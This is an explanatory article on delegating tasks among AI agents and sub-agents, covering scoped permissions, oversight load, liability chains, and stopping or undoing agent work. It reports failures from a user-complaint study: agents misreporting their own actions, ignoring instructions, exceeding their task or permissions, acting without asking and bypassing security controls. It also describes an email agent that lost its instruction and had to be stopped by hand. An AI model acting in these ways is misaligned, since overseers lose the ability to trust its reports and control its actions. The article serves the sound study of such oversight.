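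A harness can record which pages each agent read, so that a person can later find the source. It can also keep permissions out of ordinary conversation. South and colleagues recommend this because an attacker who influences how a model translates the user's limits into formal rules could widen those limits. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, for example by keeping the sub-agent on Birch from spending more than $15, but they can't prevent an agent from leaving a fact out of a report.

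### How much freedom to give

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, bases an agent's freedom on features of the task, including how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), whether its effects can be undone (reversibility) and how much harm a failure would do (criticality). An agent can add up revenue figures alone, because a program can check the sum and a mistake is easy to correct, but it should get a person's approval before emailing the figures to investors. For high-stakes work, permissions should last only as long as the task. If a reversible subtask fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent, but if an irreversible and critical one fails, the system should stop or call a person.

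They also propose that an agent delegate a subtask only if someone can check the result precisely, and otherwise divide it further. This suits software that comes with tests, but it is harder to apply to the question of why Birch grew, which no test can settle. Each further division also adds a handoff where information can get lost.

In research on human organisations, the span of control is the number of subordinates that one manager can supervise well. If 20 sub-agents each ask for approval three times an hour and each request takes two minutes to judge, they create two hours of work every hour, so one person can supervise at most ten. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code can start up to a thousand copies of itself in one run, far too many for individual approvals.

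The second idea, the zone of indifference, covers the instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues write that for current models this zone includes nearly everything that safety training and standing instructions don't forbid. A misunderstanding can therefore pass down a chain of agents without any of them objecting. The researchers want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person, more often when the stakes are high. But if agents ask too often, people stop paying attention, which is the same problem as prompt fatigue.

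*Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no experiments, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents bid for work and build reputations. Ibrahim and Li have since tested one way to enforce narrowing permissions. They describe the two projects as complementary, with Tomašev and colleagues addressing whether and to whom to delegate, and their framework enforcing the decision. Ibrahim and Li's proofs and speed tests provide no evidence on whether setting an agent's freedom by these three properties leads to better results.

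### What users complain about

Users' most common complaint about delegated work is more mundane than hidden instructions or stolen files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about programming or running models, for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. It excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human judgements, 95% of the labels it assigned were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

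| Failure | Share of reports (%) |
|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4 |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0 |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5 |
| Misreporting its own actions | 10.3 |
| Using far more resources than expected | 9.1 |
| Going beyond the task | 7.5 |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2 |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2 |
| Starting needless sub-agents or giving them too much power | 0.6 |

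These figures measure what people post about, not how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they had met most often were not the ones that dominated the Reddit posts. The low figure for sub-agents is especially hard to interpret because the posts date from January 2025 to June 2026, and many users had no sub-agents for much of that time. Users may also blame the main agent for a sub-agent's mistake.

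In the survey, people rated failures as more serious when they expected them to be harder to notice. The failures rated as both more serious and harder to notice included bypassing security controls, acting without permission and delegating without permission. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Most of those ratings could only reflect what people had noticed, so such a survey may miss agents that exceed their permissions undetected.

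The most common long-term remedy users proposed (36% of proposals) was to change the agent's instructions, the only layer of control that software doesn't enforce. When an agent had exceeded its authority, users turned more to permissions. After an agent changed too much code, one participant discarded all its changes, made the correction by hand and began inspecting every change instead of trusting the agent's summary.

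### Who answers for harm

Suppose the sub-agent on Birch signs up for a $500 subscription because its permission lacked a spending limit. The sub-agent can't repay the money, so a person or company has to. The user set the task, a developer configured the agents, another company may have supplied the model, and the seller accepted the order.

The law of agency deals with people who act for others. South and colleagues explain that under its doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by an agent's actions if an outsider could reasonably believe that the agent had permission. They say it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI. In one early case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its chatbot, but it lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own service. By that reasoning, a company can't avoid responsibility just by blaming a sub-agent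 inside its product. The case is less helpful when the agents in a chain belong to different companies.

For those chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C causes a loss, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. Accepting liability is useful only if a company backing the agent can pay for the losses. They warn against placing a person in the chain just to take the blame for an outcome that person has no real control over.

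All of this requires a record of who authorised what. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose time-limited signed authorisations that tie each agent's actions to a person, partly so that owners can't deny that an agent was theirs. Such a record would show that the user approved the search for reports on Birch, but not whether the user, the developer or the seller should have prevented the subscription. *Agents of Chaos*, a study that tested agents in realistic settings in February 2026, likewise concluded that responsibility for harm further down a chain remains unresolved.

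### Stopping and undoing the work

In February, Fortune (2026) reported on a user named Yue whose agent had worked well in a test inbox for weeks. In her real inbox, it lost her original instruction, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She had to stop only one agent on one machine, but a group of sub-agents may be spread over several machines, and some may belong to other companies.

To stop a group of agents, the harness must first prevent new ones from starting. If it stops the sub-agent on Birch while the main agent is still running, the main agent may treat the missing report as an ordinary failure and start a replacement. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such replacements for reversible work, so a system that follows their proposal must distinguish a deliberate stop from a failure. It is safer to block new sub-agents, stop the main agent and then stop the rest. To do this,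 the harness needs a complete list of running agents, including any that sub-agents started.

Withdrawing permissions works even if the list of agents is incomplete. In Ibrahim and Li's system, if Alice cancels her delegation to the planner, all the agents below it fail their next check. But an agent keeps its access if another user has also authorised it, because one valid chain is enough. With signed credentials, an agent can continue until its credential expires unless the websites check for withdrawals. Short expiry times therefore limit how long a forgotten agent can act. An agent on another company's computers may keep running and adding charges after it loses access.

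Undoing the work is harder than stopping it. If the sub-agent on Birch entered a wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet and the main agent based its ranking on it, restoring the figure leaves the ranking wrong. The harness needs a log of each change and of the later work that relied on it. The harness can avoid part of the problem by giving each sub-agent a separate copy of the files, which Claude Code supports for code. Until someone merges the changes, the harness can undo them by deleting the copy.

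Restoring a saved copy cannot undo a sent email, and a refund for a purchased report depends on the seller. However, a developer can leave such steps until the end. If the sub-agents only prepare their purchases and the main agent submits them together after the user approves, stopping the group before submission wastes only the tokens it has used.
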